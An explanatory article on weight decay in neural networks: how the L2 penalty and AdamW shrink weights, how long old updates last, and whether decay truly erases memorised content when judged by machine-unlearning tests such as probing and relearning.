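# Weight decay, and whether it removes unwanted learned content from neural networks

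## What is weight decay, and what would count as removing something learned?

Weight decay multiplies every weight in a neural network by a number slightly below 1 at each training step, so weights shrink towards zero unless the training data keep pushing them away. Researchers have used it since the 1980s, mostly to make networks perform better on examples outside their training data, and it remains a standard part of training. Some also credit it with removing unwanted content, such as memorised examples, outdated knowledge or hidden behaviours. Judging that claim requires calculating how weights shrink and deciding what "removed" should mean.

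A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step, the training program runs the network on some examples and computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. It then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate, η, sets the size of the move. A common problem is overfitting, in which the network fits accidental patterns in its training examples and does worse on new ones.

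A network memorises a particular example when it fits that example in a way that follows from no general rule. Suppose one web page in a language model's training data gives a plumber's telephone number as 555-0142. Nothing else in the data implies those digits, so a model that reliably completes the page has memorised them. Real models do this. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reported 32 memorised passages with contact details, 16 of them belonging to private individuals. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) gave language models up to 80 tokens (word fragments) of the text before a telephone number in the training data and had them continue it. Their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, exactly reproduced two of 61 ordinary US numbers (about 3%) and four of 81 written with the country code (about 5%).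 These rates are rough because the counts are so small.

### The arithmetic for one weight

The textbook way to get the shrinking is to add a penalty to the loss. The L2 penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights, where λ, the decay coefficient, sets its strength. Take a single weight w, and let g be the gradient of the original loss for that weight. The penalty contributes (λ/2)w², whose slope is λw, so the full gradient is g + λw. A plain gradient step subtracts η times that amount:

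w_new = w − η(g + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

Each step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ) and then adds the usual update, −ηg. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.01, the factor is 0.9999, so decay shrinks the weight by 0.01% per step. The shrinkage compounds, and a weight that receives no gradient keeps only about 37% of its value after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

A weight that matters to the loss fares differently. As it shrinks, the errors grow and the gradient pushes back, until the weight settles where g = −λw and the two forces cancel. How much decay takes from a weight therefore depends on how strongly the current training data support it. (All this holds for plain gradient descent. Many modern optimisers rescale the gradient, and a variant named decoupled weight decay keeps the shrinking outside that rescaling.)

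### Where the idea of removal comes from

In 1988 Hanson and Pratt, in *Comparing Biases for Minimal Network Construction with Back-Propagation*, derived this exponential decay from a penalty on squared weights. They credited the general approach to David Rumelhart and noted that decay was already in general use, though mostly unpublished. They wanted to make networks smaller by removing connections and hidden units (the units between input and output). They thought uniform decay was poorly suited to this because it shrinks large and small weights at the same rate, and tested two other penalties instead. On small logic problems those penalties did leave fewer working units, but on one problem up to 75% of runs failed to reach a solution in the allotted time.

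Krogh and Hertz (1991) supplied the theory in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They claimed that decay suppresses components of the weights that are irrelevant to the task and reduces the effect of noisy targets. Their proof concerns a linear network, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs. A "teacher" network with fixed weights supplies the correct answers, and the learner is trained to match them.

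If there are fewer training examples than weights, many different settings of the weights fit every example perfectly. The simplest case is an input that is zero in all the training examples. Its weight never affects the output, so its gradient is always zero, and without decay it keeps its starting value. The same is true of any combination of weights, or direction, that has no effect on the output for the training inputs. With decay, the component of the weights along such a direction shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time, leaving the smallest set of weights that fits the data. Along a direction that does affect the output, the noise-free equations show the learner settling at A/(A + λ) of the teacher's value, where A measures how strongly the training inputs vary in that direction. If A is large compared with λ, decay removes almost none of that value.

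Krogh and Hertz then added random errors to the teacher's answers. In this case decay both helps and hurts, because it shrinks the fit to the errors and the fit to the truth together. The best λ is the variance of the noise divided by the average squared size of the teacher's weights. They also tried decay on a network with about 8,400 weights that learned to pronounce English words, and its error on unseen words fell. But their theory is only a local approximation for non-linear networks like that one, and they said there is no general proof that the smallest solution is the best.

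The idea that weight decay removes content comes from the claim about irrelevant components, which is narrower than it sounds. A component is "irrelevant" when the training data carry no information about that direction, and content can be undesirable, or useless to the person who runs the model, without meeting that definition. The plumber's number is undesirable, but knowing the digits lowers the loss as long as the page stays in the training data. In a linear network, gradient steps never move the weights along a direction the data do not exercise, so on a fixed training set any value there is left over from the random start. Strictly, then, the theorem describes the fading of initial values, not of anything the network learned. It applies to erasure only if the examples that supported the memorised number have since left the training data. In a linear network, the same exponential decay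 then applies to whatever the remaining data do not exercise.

Later writers took that step mostly without saying so. Reed and Marks (1999), in the textbook *Neural Smithing*, wrote that inessential weights "decay to zero and can be removed", meaning that the connections can be pruned. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, go further and treat decay as a mechanism for forgetting, at least where data arrive once in a stream and never return. In one of their experiments, a network classified handwritten characters while the labels were shuffled every 2,500 steps. Gradient descent averaged 26% accuracy without decay and 80% with well-chosen decay on the final layer alone. They suggest that decay clears out the old labels. That may well be right, but the new labels also contradicted the old ones, so ordinary updates did part of the clearing. Accuracy on the new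 labels also does not show whether a trace of the old ones survived.

### Preventing and erasing

A network may lack the plumber's number because decay acted from the first training step and the weights never fitted the digits, or because it learned the number and later lost it. People describe both as decay "removing" memorised content, but only the second is removal. Krogh and Hertz's result on noisy targets concerns prevention, since it shows that decay keeps a network from fully fitting the noise.

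Prevention and erasure require different experiments. If a network trained without decay learns the number and one trained with decay doesn't, that is evidence of prevention. To show erasure, the experimenter has to confirm that a network has learned the number, remove the page from the training data, continue training with decay, and test for the number again. A second copy of that network should go through the same continued training without decay, because new examples can overwrite old content on their own.

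Leaving the page out before training also counts as prevention, and it provides the usual standard for judging erasure. Machine unlearning is the field that tries to remove chosen content from a trained model. The forget set is the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the examples whose influence should stay. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that nobody can find and delete one training example in a model's parameters as they would a row in a database. Researchers therefore treat a new model, trained from scratch without the forget set, as the "gold standard". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that produce a model at least approximately indistinguishable from that one.

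Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the requirement in terms of information. The mutual information between the final weights and the answer must be zero. If the plumber's number had ended in 7 instead of 2, the weights after a successful removal should not be predictably different. Shrinking the weights is not enough by itself, because multiplying a weight by 0.9999 is reversible. The trace of the digits gets smaller but can in principle be recovered, until rounding or the randomness of later updates masks it.

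### Three tests of removal

Nobody can check that definition directly on a large model, so researchers use tests that approximate it. The least demanding test checks whether the behaviour still appears. Researchers give the model the text that preceded the plumber's number, then rephrase the request and try another language, to see whether it produces the number. The model passes if it does no better than a model that was never trained on the page.

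Whether a model appears to have forgotten something depends on the questions used to test it. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It scored 77% lower than the unmodified model on the original measure, which rated how familiar its continuations of Potter text seemed, but did about as well as the unmodified model on trivia questions about the books. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that exact removal requires more than matching the retrained model on a finite set of prompts.

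Doing worse than the never-taught model is also a bad sign. A model that never saw the page may still predict the plumber's area code from the name of the town. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, trained small language models on the birth cities of invented people and then applied several unlearning methods. The treated models gave the correct city a far lower probability than a model that had never been trained on that person. Avoiding one particular answer in this way implies that the model still contains information about it.

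A stricter test is to look for a trace of the content inside the network. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to identify the content from the network's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output). For the plumber's number, a probe might try to recover the last digit from the activations at the point where the number should begin. Kaleem checked whether probes are reliable by building models that were known to still encode the content. He trained only the upper layers to stop giving the cities and froze the lower layers, which therefore still encoded them. He then scored how well each test distinguished these models from models that had never been taught the cities, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Tests of behaviour scored between 0.51 and 0.58, while probes on the last layer scored between 0.81 and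 0.89.

Finding a trace of the content does not always mean that unlearning failed. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to image classifiers and, for most of them, recovered much of the supposedly forgotten information by adjusting internal features. But the same thing happened after retraining from a pretrained checkpoint, because the checkpoint's earlier general training had supplied the features. So the comparison has to be with a model that was not trained on the content at any stage. Probes can also miss information. Deeb and Roger observe that probes read activations, and that information can be in the weights without appearing in the activations in a readable form.

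The relearning test is the strictest of the three. Researchers retrain the model briefly and measure whether it regains the content faster than a model that never learned it would pick it up. If the plumber's number comes back after two exposures and a never-taught model needs forty, the weights still held most of it. Kaleem's results support treating this test as stricter than probing, at least for small models. After one unlearning method, the probes found almost nothing, yet the models relearned the cities faster than a never-taught model learned them.

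The test means little without the never-taught model for comparison. Deeb and Roger criticized earlier work because a count of retraining steps alone cannot show whether the content was hidden or gone. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a collection of unlearning benchmarks, accordingly uses models that never trained on the forget set as its reference when it retrains unlearned ones. In another version of the test, Deeb and Roger avoid re-teaching the answer by retraining on some of the forgotten facts and testing on others that nobody could infer from them. In the running example, this would mean retraining on other forgotten telephone numbers and then asking for the plumber's. If the model answers 555-0142, it cannot have learned the number from the retraining.

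Weight decay shrinks a network's weights, and the size of the weights can change how fast the network learns. The never-taught model should therefore have gone through the same decay as the model under test.

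## How do the L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay shrink the weights?

In plain gradient descent, the L2 penalty and decoupled weight decay both multiply every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step. But most large networks are trained with an optimiser that rescales the gradients, and there the two methods differ. With the same λ, the penalty can shrink one weight a hundred times faster than decoupled decay would, so how far an old pattern has shrunk can't be worked out from λ alone.

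The rescaling optimiser is usually Adam, which Kingma and Ba introduced in 2014, or its variant AdamW. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, still treat AdamW as the standard for pretraining language models (the long first phase of training, on general text), though a newer optimiser, Muon, reached a lower loss in their pretraining runs.

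### Adam with a penalty, and AdamW

In plain gradient descent, a weight with gradients around 1 moves a hundred times as far as one with gradients around 0.01. Adam evens this out. For each weight it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and a running average of the squared gradient, v:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

With the usual settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m mostly reflects the last ten or so steps and v roughly the last thousand. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects for this by dividing m by 1 − β₁^t and v by 1 − β₂^t, where t is the step number, which gives m̂ and v̂. The square root of v̂ is the typical size of the gradient, and the weight moves by −η m̂/(√v̂ + ε), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A steady gradient of 0.01 and a steady gradient of 1 therefore both move their weights by about η per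 step. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ stays small and so do the steps.

The shrinking term can go into the gradient before Adam averages it, or it can act on the weight directly. The second option is decoupled weight decay, and the version of Adam that uses it is called AdamW.

| | Adam with an L2 penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient that enters the averages | G = g + λw | G = g |
| Average of the gradient | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)G | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)G |
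| Average of the squared gradient | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)G² | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)G² |
| New weight | w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) | (1 − ηλ)w − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε) |

Suppose λ = 0.001 and two weights both equal 1. The first has a typical gradient of 0.01 and the second a typical gradient of 1. The L2 penalty adds λw = 0.001 to both gradients. Adam then divides each gradient by its typical size, so the penalty shrinks the first weight by about 0.1η per step (0.001/0.01) and the second by about 0.001η. AdamW doesn't divide the decay term, so it shrinks both weights by 0.001η.

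The penalty inside Adam therefore acts fastest on weights with small gradients, and small gradients are what one would expect where the data no longer support something. Take the extreme case of a weight whose gradient from the loss is exactly zero. The averages then contain nothing except the penalty, m̂ and √v̂ are both close to λw, and their ratio is close to 1. The weight moves towards zero by about η per step at first, whatever the value of λ. With η = 0.001, a weight of 1 loses most of its value within about 1,000 steps. AdamW, with λ = 0.001, removes 0.1% of it in the same time. (The fast rate begins only after v has lost the larger gradients from the time when the weight was in use, which can take several thousand steps.)

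The two methods also differ in how large a loss gradient it takes to stop a weight from shrinking. Adam with a penalty divides the loss gradient and the penalty by the same number, so they still cancel where they do in plain gradient descent, at g = −λw. In the example, an average loss gradient of 0.001 opposing the penalty holds either weight at 1. AdamW divides only the loss gradient. Holding the second weight at 1 still takes an average gradient of 0.001, but 0.00001 is enough for the first, a thousandth of its typical gradient. This arithmetic suggests that AdamW removes much less of the content that the data support only weakly.

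### Why AdamW replaced the penalty

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) argued for decoupling in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*. They observed that common software libraries offered only the penalty and often called it "weight decay". They proved that no setting of the penalty reproduces direct decay in an optimiser that rescales the gradients of different weights by different amounts. They then trained image classifiers with both methods. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Adam's best results with the penalty were about as good as its results without it. AdamW reduced the error on unseen images by 15% relative to Adam, and its best λ depended less on the learning rate, which made both settings easier to choose. They suggested that the penalty fails in Adam because it barely shrinks weights with large gradients.

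Their original version multiplies λ by a schedule factor but not by the learning rate. PyTorch and other major libraries multiply λ by the learning rate, as in the table above. Wang and Aitchison (2024) point out this difference in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*. The difference matters a great deal when reading experiments, because λ = 0.1 typically removes a few thousandths of a percent of each weight per step in the library version but would remove 10% in the original version at full schedule.

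In *Understanding Decoupled and Early Weight Decay*, Bjorck, Weinberger and Gomes (2021) argue instead that the penalty fails because its gradients can "drown out" the loss gradient in Adam's averages. Suppose the first weight above had a typical loss gradient of 0.0001. The penalty's 0.001 would be ten times larger, √v̂ would be about 0.001, and the loss gradient could move the weight by at most about 0.1η per step instead of η. The penalty would keep shrinking the weight until λw was about as small as the loss gradient, even if the weight was useful. In a translation model, Bjorck and colleagues found that the ratio of m to the size of the weight varied by roughly two orders of magnitude between weights, so a λ that is harmless for one weight can make the penalty drown out the loss gradient for another.

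To test this, they gave Adam separate averages for the loss and for the penalty. If the rescaling itself were at fault, this should not have helped, but it brought performance roughly level with decoupled decay. In one set of runs, an agent learned Atari games with λ = 0.001. Its average score at Breakout was 52 without decay, 77 with decoupled decay, 62 with separate averages and 1 with the ordinary penalty. The ordinary penalty lowered the score in all eight games. Yet with λ cut to 0.000001 it scored 89 at Breakout. (These are averages of only three runs, so the smaller differences mean little.)

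Bjorck and colleagues found no overall advantage for decoupled decay over a penalty with a well-chosen λ, and they suspect that AdamW became popular because it is easier to tune. Their finding may hold for translation and games, the tasks they tried, but there is evidence of a real gap for image classifiers. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, searched over both settings on CIFAR-10, and the best penalty run still trailed the best AdamW run by about half a percentage point. These comparisons measured accuracy and scores, not whether either method removes old content.

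### How long an old update lasts

AdamW's arithmetic makes it possible to follow a single update through the rest of training. Write u for the change that the gradient step adds, so u = −η m̂/(√v̂ + ε), and write a for the decay factor 1 − ηλ. Starting from w₀, the first three steps give

w₁ = a·w₀ + u₁

w₂ = a²·w₀ + a·u₁ + u₂

w₃ = a³·w₀ + a²·u₁ + a·u₂ + u₃

After any number of steps, the weight is the sum of its starting value and every update so far, each multiplied by one factor of (1 − ηλ) for every step since it entered. The product of these factors, called the cumulative decay factor, is the share of an old update that is still directly present. When the learning rate changes during training, each factor uses the learning rate of its own step, and the product is very nearly e raised to the power of −λ times the sum of the learning rates since the update entered.

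Wang and Aitchison describe the resulting weights as a moving average of past updates, scaled up by a constant. Recent updates count most, and older ones fade exponentially with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, after which an update retains about 37% of its original size.

*Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, each step then removes 0.003% of every weight. At that rate, an update's direct contribution to the weights halves in ln 2/(0.0003 × 0.1), or about 23,100 steps, and about 5% of it remains after 100,000 steps.

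That figure assumes a constant learning rate, but training runs usually lower it over time. If the learning rate falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, decay weakens too and barely shrinks what the model learns late in the run. An update from the start keeps about 22% of its size at the end of the run, instead of the 5% it would keep at a constant rate. An update from the halfway point keeps about 69% instead of 22%.

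Suppose the model learned the plumber's telephone number around step 10,000 and never saw the page again. By step 33,100, at the constant rate, decay has halved what those updates directly contribute to the weights, but the model isn't necessarily half as likely to give the number. Decay has shrunk every other update of the same age by the same proportion, including those that taught the model grammar, but later text keeps renewing the grammar. The later updates also came from a network that already contained the digits, so they may have built on the digits or happened to disturb them. The cumulative decay factor doesn't account for these effects because it measures only how much of the original change is left.

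Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a narrower set of examples, uses far weaker settings. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, the product ηλ is one ten-millionth, so decay shrinks the weights by about 0.01% over 1,000 steps. Halving an old update at that rate would take almost 7 million steps. If a model loses some behaviour during a fine-tune like this one, the new gradient updates are the likely cause, because decay shrinks the old weights too little to explain it.

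Bjorck and colleagues found that weight decay acts slowly when it starts late in training. They trained image classifiers with decay throughout, with no decay, with decay only up to epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and with decay only after epoch 50. Without decay, the norm of the weights grew sharply in the early epochs. When decay began at epoch 50, the norm took many more epochs to fall to the level of networks trained with decay from the start. Late decay also improved accuracy little, whereas stopping decay at epoch 50 barely reduced accuracy, which confirmed an earlier result by other researchers. The experiments did not track any particular content, but erasure depends on late decay of this kind, and the results give little reason to expect a quick effect from switching decay on after the content has been learned.

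### Setting λ for larger models and datasets

How much of an old update survives depends on settings that developers choose, and there are now rules for choosing them. Wang and Aitchison propose measuring the timescale in epochs instead of steps. They trained image classifiers on subsets of the ImageNet photo collection, and a language model with 124 million parameters on a quarter, half and all of a web-text dataset. The best λ fell as the dataset grew, while the best timescale in epochs stayed fairly stable. They therefore recommend dividing λ by K when there is K times as much data. *Straight to Zero* repeats this rule.

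Under the rule, lengthening a run by using a larger dataset does not make an update from a tenth of the way through training fade more. The update keeps the same direct share at the end, provided that the number of epochs and the shape of the schedule are the same. A developer who instead leaves λ at 0.1 and trains for longer does get more fading. The evidence for the rule in language models is fairly thin, with a single run per setting.

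How λ should change with width, the number of units in each layer, is less settled. A popular recipe lowers the learning rate η in proportion to width, which lengthens the timescale unless λ rises to compensate. Wang and Aitchison raise λ in proportion to width to keep the timescale fixed. In *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend raising λ only with the square root of width, to keep constant how strongly each layer amplifies its input. In their language models, this amplification depended on both width and the ratio of η to λ.

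If a developer makes a model four times as wide, Wang and Aitchison's rule and Fan and colleagues' rule both divide η by 4. Wang and Aitchison's rule also multiplies λ by 4, so an old update fades at the same rate per step as before. Fan and colleagues' rule multiplies λ by only 2, so the update takes twice as many steps to fade. Both groups chose their rules to make training work well, not to control how long old content lasts.

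### Why the weights settle instead of reaching zero

Decay does not take every weight to zero, partly because the gradient of the data loss opposes it, as in plain gradient descent. AdamW limits the size of this opposing update. A gradient that always points the same way moves the weight by about η per step, and decay removes ηλw, so the weight stops growing at about 1/λ. With λ = 0.1 that limit is 10, which is very large for a weight in a language model.

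The other reason is noise. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, and much of the gradient reflects which examples happened to be in it. Kosson and colleagues worked out what happens if noise dominates entirely. Think of the weights that feed one unit as an arrow in space, with C weights and a length equal to their norm. A random update is on average at right angles to the arrow, so by Pythagoras's theorem it makes the arrow longer. Adam's rescaling gives each update a squared length of about η²C in total, whatever the size of the weights. Decay multiplies the squared norm by (1 − ηλ)², which removes about 2ηλ times the squared norm. The gain is fixed and the loss grows with the norm, so the two balance when

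2ηλ‖w‖² = η²C, or ‖w‖ = √(ηC/2λ)

With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, a typical weight at this balance is about 0.039. Weights that start out larger shrink toward this size because decay outweighs the updates, and smaller ones grow toward it for the opposite reason.

Real gradients are not pure noise, so the calculation needed checking. It also predicts how far the weight vector should turn at each step. Kosson and colleagues tracked an image classifier and a 124-million-parameter language model at constant learning rates, and the measured turning settled at the predicted value. The match was best in layers followed by a normalisation layer, which removes the effect of the weights' overall size. Wang and Aitchison varied λ while keeping ηλ fixed and found that the average size of the weights was roughly proportional to 1/λ, as the formula implies.

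Not every run reaches the balance. In one translation model that Kosson and colleagues trained, λ was too small to have much effect before training ended. Runs that reach the balance can also leave it. The balance norm falls with the learning rate, but the decay slows too, and near the end of training the weights can no longer shrink fast enough to stay at that norm. The short fine-tune above would never get near a new balance, so its final norm would come almost entirely from the earlier training.

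Once decay and new updates balance, the norm stays constant, but new updates keep replacing old ones. With the pretraining settings above, the direct share of any old update halves every 23,100 steps, so a steady norm does not show that old content is being preserved. In the linear theory of Krogh and Hertz, a component that the data do not exercise decays to zero. In AdamW this happens only where the gradient is exactly zero. If the gradient is tiny and random, dividing by √v̂ enlarges it to nearly the same step size as any other gradient, and the weight ends up fluctuating around zero with a noise level of about 0.039. Any trace of the plumber's digits in such a weight would keep halving even though the weight itself kept fluctuating.

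## Can the weights shrink while the behaviour stays the same?

If every weight in a simple network shrinks by the same proportion, the network still gives the same answers, but with less confidence. If a normalisation layer follows the weights, as in most modern networks, shrinking them does not change the output. However, it makes each later training step change the network's behaviour more, and much of what people credit to weight decay seems to come from that.

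### Shrinking every weight by the same factor

Take a network with L layers and no biases (constants that a layer adds to its sums), in which the hidden units apply the ReLU function. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so multiplying its input by a positive number c multiplies its output by c too. Now multiply every weight in the network by c. The first layer's outputs become c times as large. The second layer multiplies these by weights that are also c times as large, so its outputs change by a factor of c². After L layers,

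f(x; cw) = c^L · f(x; w)

A classifier gives each class a score and chooses the class with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which one is highest, but it does change the probabilities, which the network computes by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

Suppose a three-layer network gives the scores 4, 1 and 0, and decay shrinks every weight to 0.9 of its value. Since 0.9³ = 0.729, the scores become about 2.92, 0.73 and 0, and the top probability falls from about 0.94 to 0.86. With the pretraining settings of the previous section (η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1), that much shrinkage takes about 3,500 steps if no gradient counteracts it. If every weight were halved, the top probability would be 0.44, but the predicted class would stay the same.

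Suppose a network of this kind gives those three scores at each of the seven digits of the plumber's number, 555-0142, with the correct digit always scoring highest. If the program picks the most probable digit each time, it produces the number both before and after the shrinking. If it draws digits at random according to their probabilities, the shrinking lowers the chance of getting the whole number from about 63% to 34%. Dividing the new scores by 0.729 restores the old ones exactly, so the network has lost nothing, even though a test that measures this chance would suggest it had lost almost half of what it had learned.

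Real networks depart from this rule in two ways. If a network has biases, scaling them along with the weights multiplies different terms by different powers of c, so the rule no longer holds exactly. Training on the data also counteracts decay more for some weights than for others, so the weights do not all shrink in proportion, which can change the network's answers.

### Why normalised layers ignore the size of their weights

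Batch normalisation is a common component of image classifiers. Each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs. The normalisation step takes that unit's sums for all the examples in a batch, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned gain γ and a learned shift β:

output = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

If the weights feeding the unit are multiplied by c, so are z, μ and σ, and c cancels. For example, sums of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Halving the weights gives sums of 1, 2 and 3, which normalise to the same values. This property is called scale invariance. Layer normalisation, which is more common in language models, computes the mean and standard deviation across a layer's units for one example at a time, so c cancels only if the weights feeding every unit in the layer shrink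 by the same factor.

*L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) examines what this means for weight decay. Scaling down the weights of a scale-invariant layer reduces the L2 penalty without changing the function the layer computes. The penalty therefore can't push the layer towards a simpler function, which was the usual reason for including it.

Decay still affects training, because it changes the gradient. Scale invariance means that L(cw) = L(w), where L is now the loss. Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇L(cw) = ∇L(w), so

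∇L(cw) = ∇L(w)/c

Halving the weights doubles the gradient. A plain gradient step then moves the weights twice as far, and because the weight vector is half as long, its direction turns about four times as much. Only the direction affects the output, so the useful measure of step size is the effective learning rate, η/‖w‖². Adam cancels the doubling of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖.

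In a scale-invariant layer, the gradient is always at right angles to the weight vector, so gradient steps tend to lengthen it. Without decay, the norm keeps growing and the effective learning rate falls towards zero. Van Laarhoven argued that decay is useful in normalised networks because it prevents this. He trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of the learning rate η and the decay strength λ. Combinations with the same predicted effective learning rate had roughly the same error on unseen images. When he reset the weights to norm 1 after every step, λ had almost no effect, except at large values.

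### How an old pattern fades in a normalised layer

Once decay and the updates balance, the length of a unit's weight vector stays steady while its direction keeps turning. Kosson and colleagues point out that the direction determines which input patterns the unit responds to. Under AdamW, they predict an average turn per step of

√(2ηλ(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁))

which is about 0.1 degrees for the pretraining settings above with β₁ = 0.9. These small turns partly cancel. If the updates were pure noise, the cosine of the angle between a weight vector and its earlier self would be about equal to the cumulative decay factor. After 23,100 steps the cosine would be 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. In a real network, data that still support a pattern keep pulling the vector back towards it.

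An old pattern can therefore fade in a normalised layer, but only because new gradient updates rotate the weights away from it. Without those updates, decay would shrink the weights without changing what the layer does.

In a fully scale-invariant network trained with plain gradient descent, changing the learning rate can remove anything that weight decay can. Suppose decay has halved the weights since the network last saw the plumber's page, and training then adds an update of size 1. In a second network without decay, those weights are still at full size, so the gradient is half as large, and a learning rate four times as high gives an update of size 2. The second weight vector is exactly twice the first and points the same way, so the two networks compute the same function. The trace of the digits has faded equally in both, even though the second network's weights never shrank.

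### Three ways that decay can improve accuracy

This argument doesn't show that the effective learning rate is the reason decay improves real networks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested that explanation in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, using two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet32, and three optimisers. The optimisers were Adam, stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which is plain gradient descent on random batches) and K-FAC. K-FAC is a second-order method, meaning that it also uses an estimate of how the loss curves to choose its steps.

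Decay worked mainly through the effective learning rate in networks trained with SGD or Adam and batch normalisation. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, decay raised the accuracy of a ResNet32 trained with SGD from 73.6% to 77.7%. When Zhang and colleagues applied decay to only some of the layers, most of the gain came from decaying the normalised layers, where the size of the weights does not affect the output. Decaying the final layer, the only one without batch normalisation, made no visible difference.

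They then ran a more direct experiment, training a network without decay and rescaling every normalised layer after each epoch to the norm it had at the same point in the run with decay. Rescaling left the predictions unchanged and affected only how much later steps changed the weights' direction. It closed nearly all of the accuracy gap between the two runs, and adding decay to the final layer closed the rest.

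Weight decay worked differently in networks trained with K-FAC and without batch normalisation, where it acted roughly like a penalty on the input-output Jacobian, which measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in its inputs. Zhang and colleagues proved an exact relationship for linear networks with standardised inputs and checked it experimentally in other networks. In a ResNet32, decay cut the squared size of the Jacobian from 2,115 to 64 under K-FAC, but only from 2,765 to 1,074 under SGD. On CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.6% under K-FAC and from 85.5% to 86.6% under SGD. They interpret this as a real limit on what the network can compute.

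With K-FAC and batch normalisation, decay helped by keeping the weights small enough for the curvature estimate to stay useful. K-FAC adds a fixed constant, called damping, to that estimate. As the weights of a normalised layer grow, the estimated curvature shrinks until the constant dominates and K-FAC behaves like an ordinary first-order method.

### Is decay "never useful as an explicit regularizer"?

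An explicit regulariser improves performance on new data by directly favouring some solutions, in this case those with small weights. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, claim in their abstract that decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer" and helps only by changing how training proceeds. Their evidence comes from image classifiers trained for many passes over the same data and language models trained for about one pass.

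For images, they trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.01 and initial learning rates of 0.001, 0.1 and 0.25. After 250 epochs they switched all the runs to 0.001. The runs ended with the same norm and the same training loss, and therefore the same L2-penalised loss, but those that began with a large learning rate had the lowest error on unseen images. If the benefit came only from small weights, the three networks should have performed equally well.

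They also tried a grid of settings and measured the error after averaging the weights over training. At a learning rate of 0.05, the error was 17% without decay and 8% with λ = 0.0075. At 0.001, it was 33% without decay and between 30% and 37% with it, with no clear trend. This comparison is weaker evidence than the first because lowering the learning rate also made decay fifty times weaker for the same λ.

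D'Angelo and colleagues attribute the benefit to noise in training. Once a classifier gets all its training examples right, larger weights make it more confident and keep lowering the usual classification loss, so the weights can grow without limit. Decay stops this growth, so the training loss levels off above zero and the gradients keep varying from batch to batch. They conjecture that this noise steers the network towards solutions whose outputs are less sensitive to small changes in the weights. They support the conjecture with experiments but do not prove it. The objective they propose also still includes the L2 penalty alongside the noise term, which is slightly at odds with the word "never".

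In the language experiments, they trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on web text for 50,000 steps, with the decay strength λ set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The gap between the loss on training text and on unseen text was close to zero in every case, and also in a 774-million-parameter model, so there was no overfitting for decay to prevent. Decay still lowered the final training loss, whereas a penalty that only restricted the model would be expected to raise it.

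They then trained the model without decay and adjusted its learning rate so that η/‖w‖ matched the runs with decay. With 32-bit numbers, the loss followed the same curve. In bfloat16, a less precise 16-bit format that is standard for large models, the matched runs diverged partway through. In a separate test with longer passages of text and a learning rate of 0.001, all three bfloat16 runs without decay diverged, while runs with decay stayed stable. So decay also helped keep bfloat16 training stable, which adjusting the learning rate to match did not.

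### Later evidence

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the matching experiment much more precisely in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained one model with AdamW and λ = 0.1, and a second without decay, changing only the second model's learning rate to match the first model's effective learning rate. The two losses differed by 0.0048 on average over training, less than the 0.011 to 0.016 between runs of one of their standard models that differed only in the random seed.

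Researchers forced the weights to follow prescribed norms in 26 comparisons covering several architectures, three optimisers and models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The average difference in loss stayed below 0.005 in every comparison.

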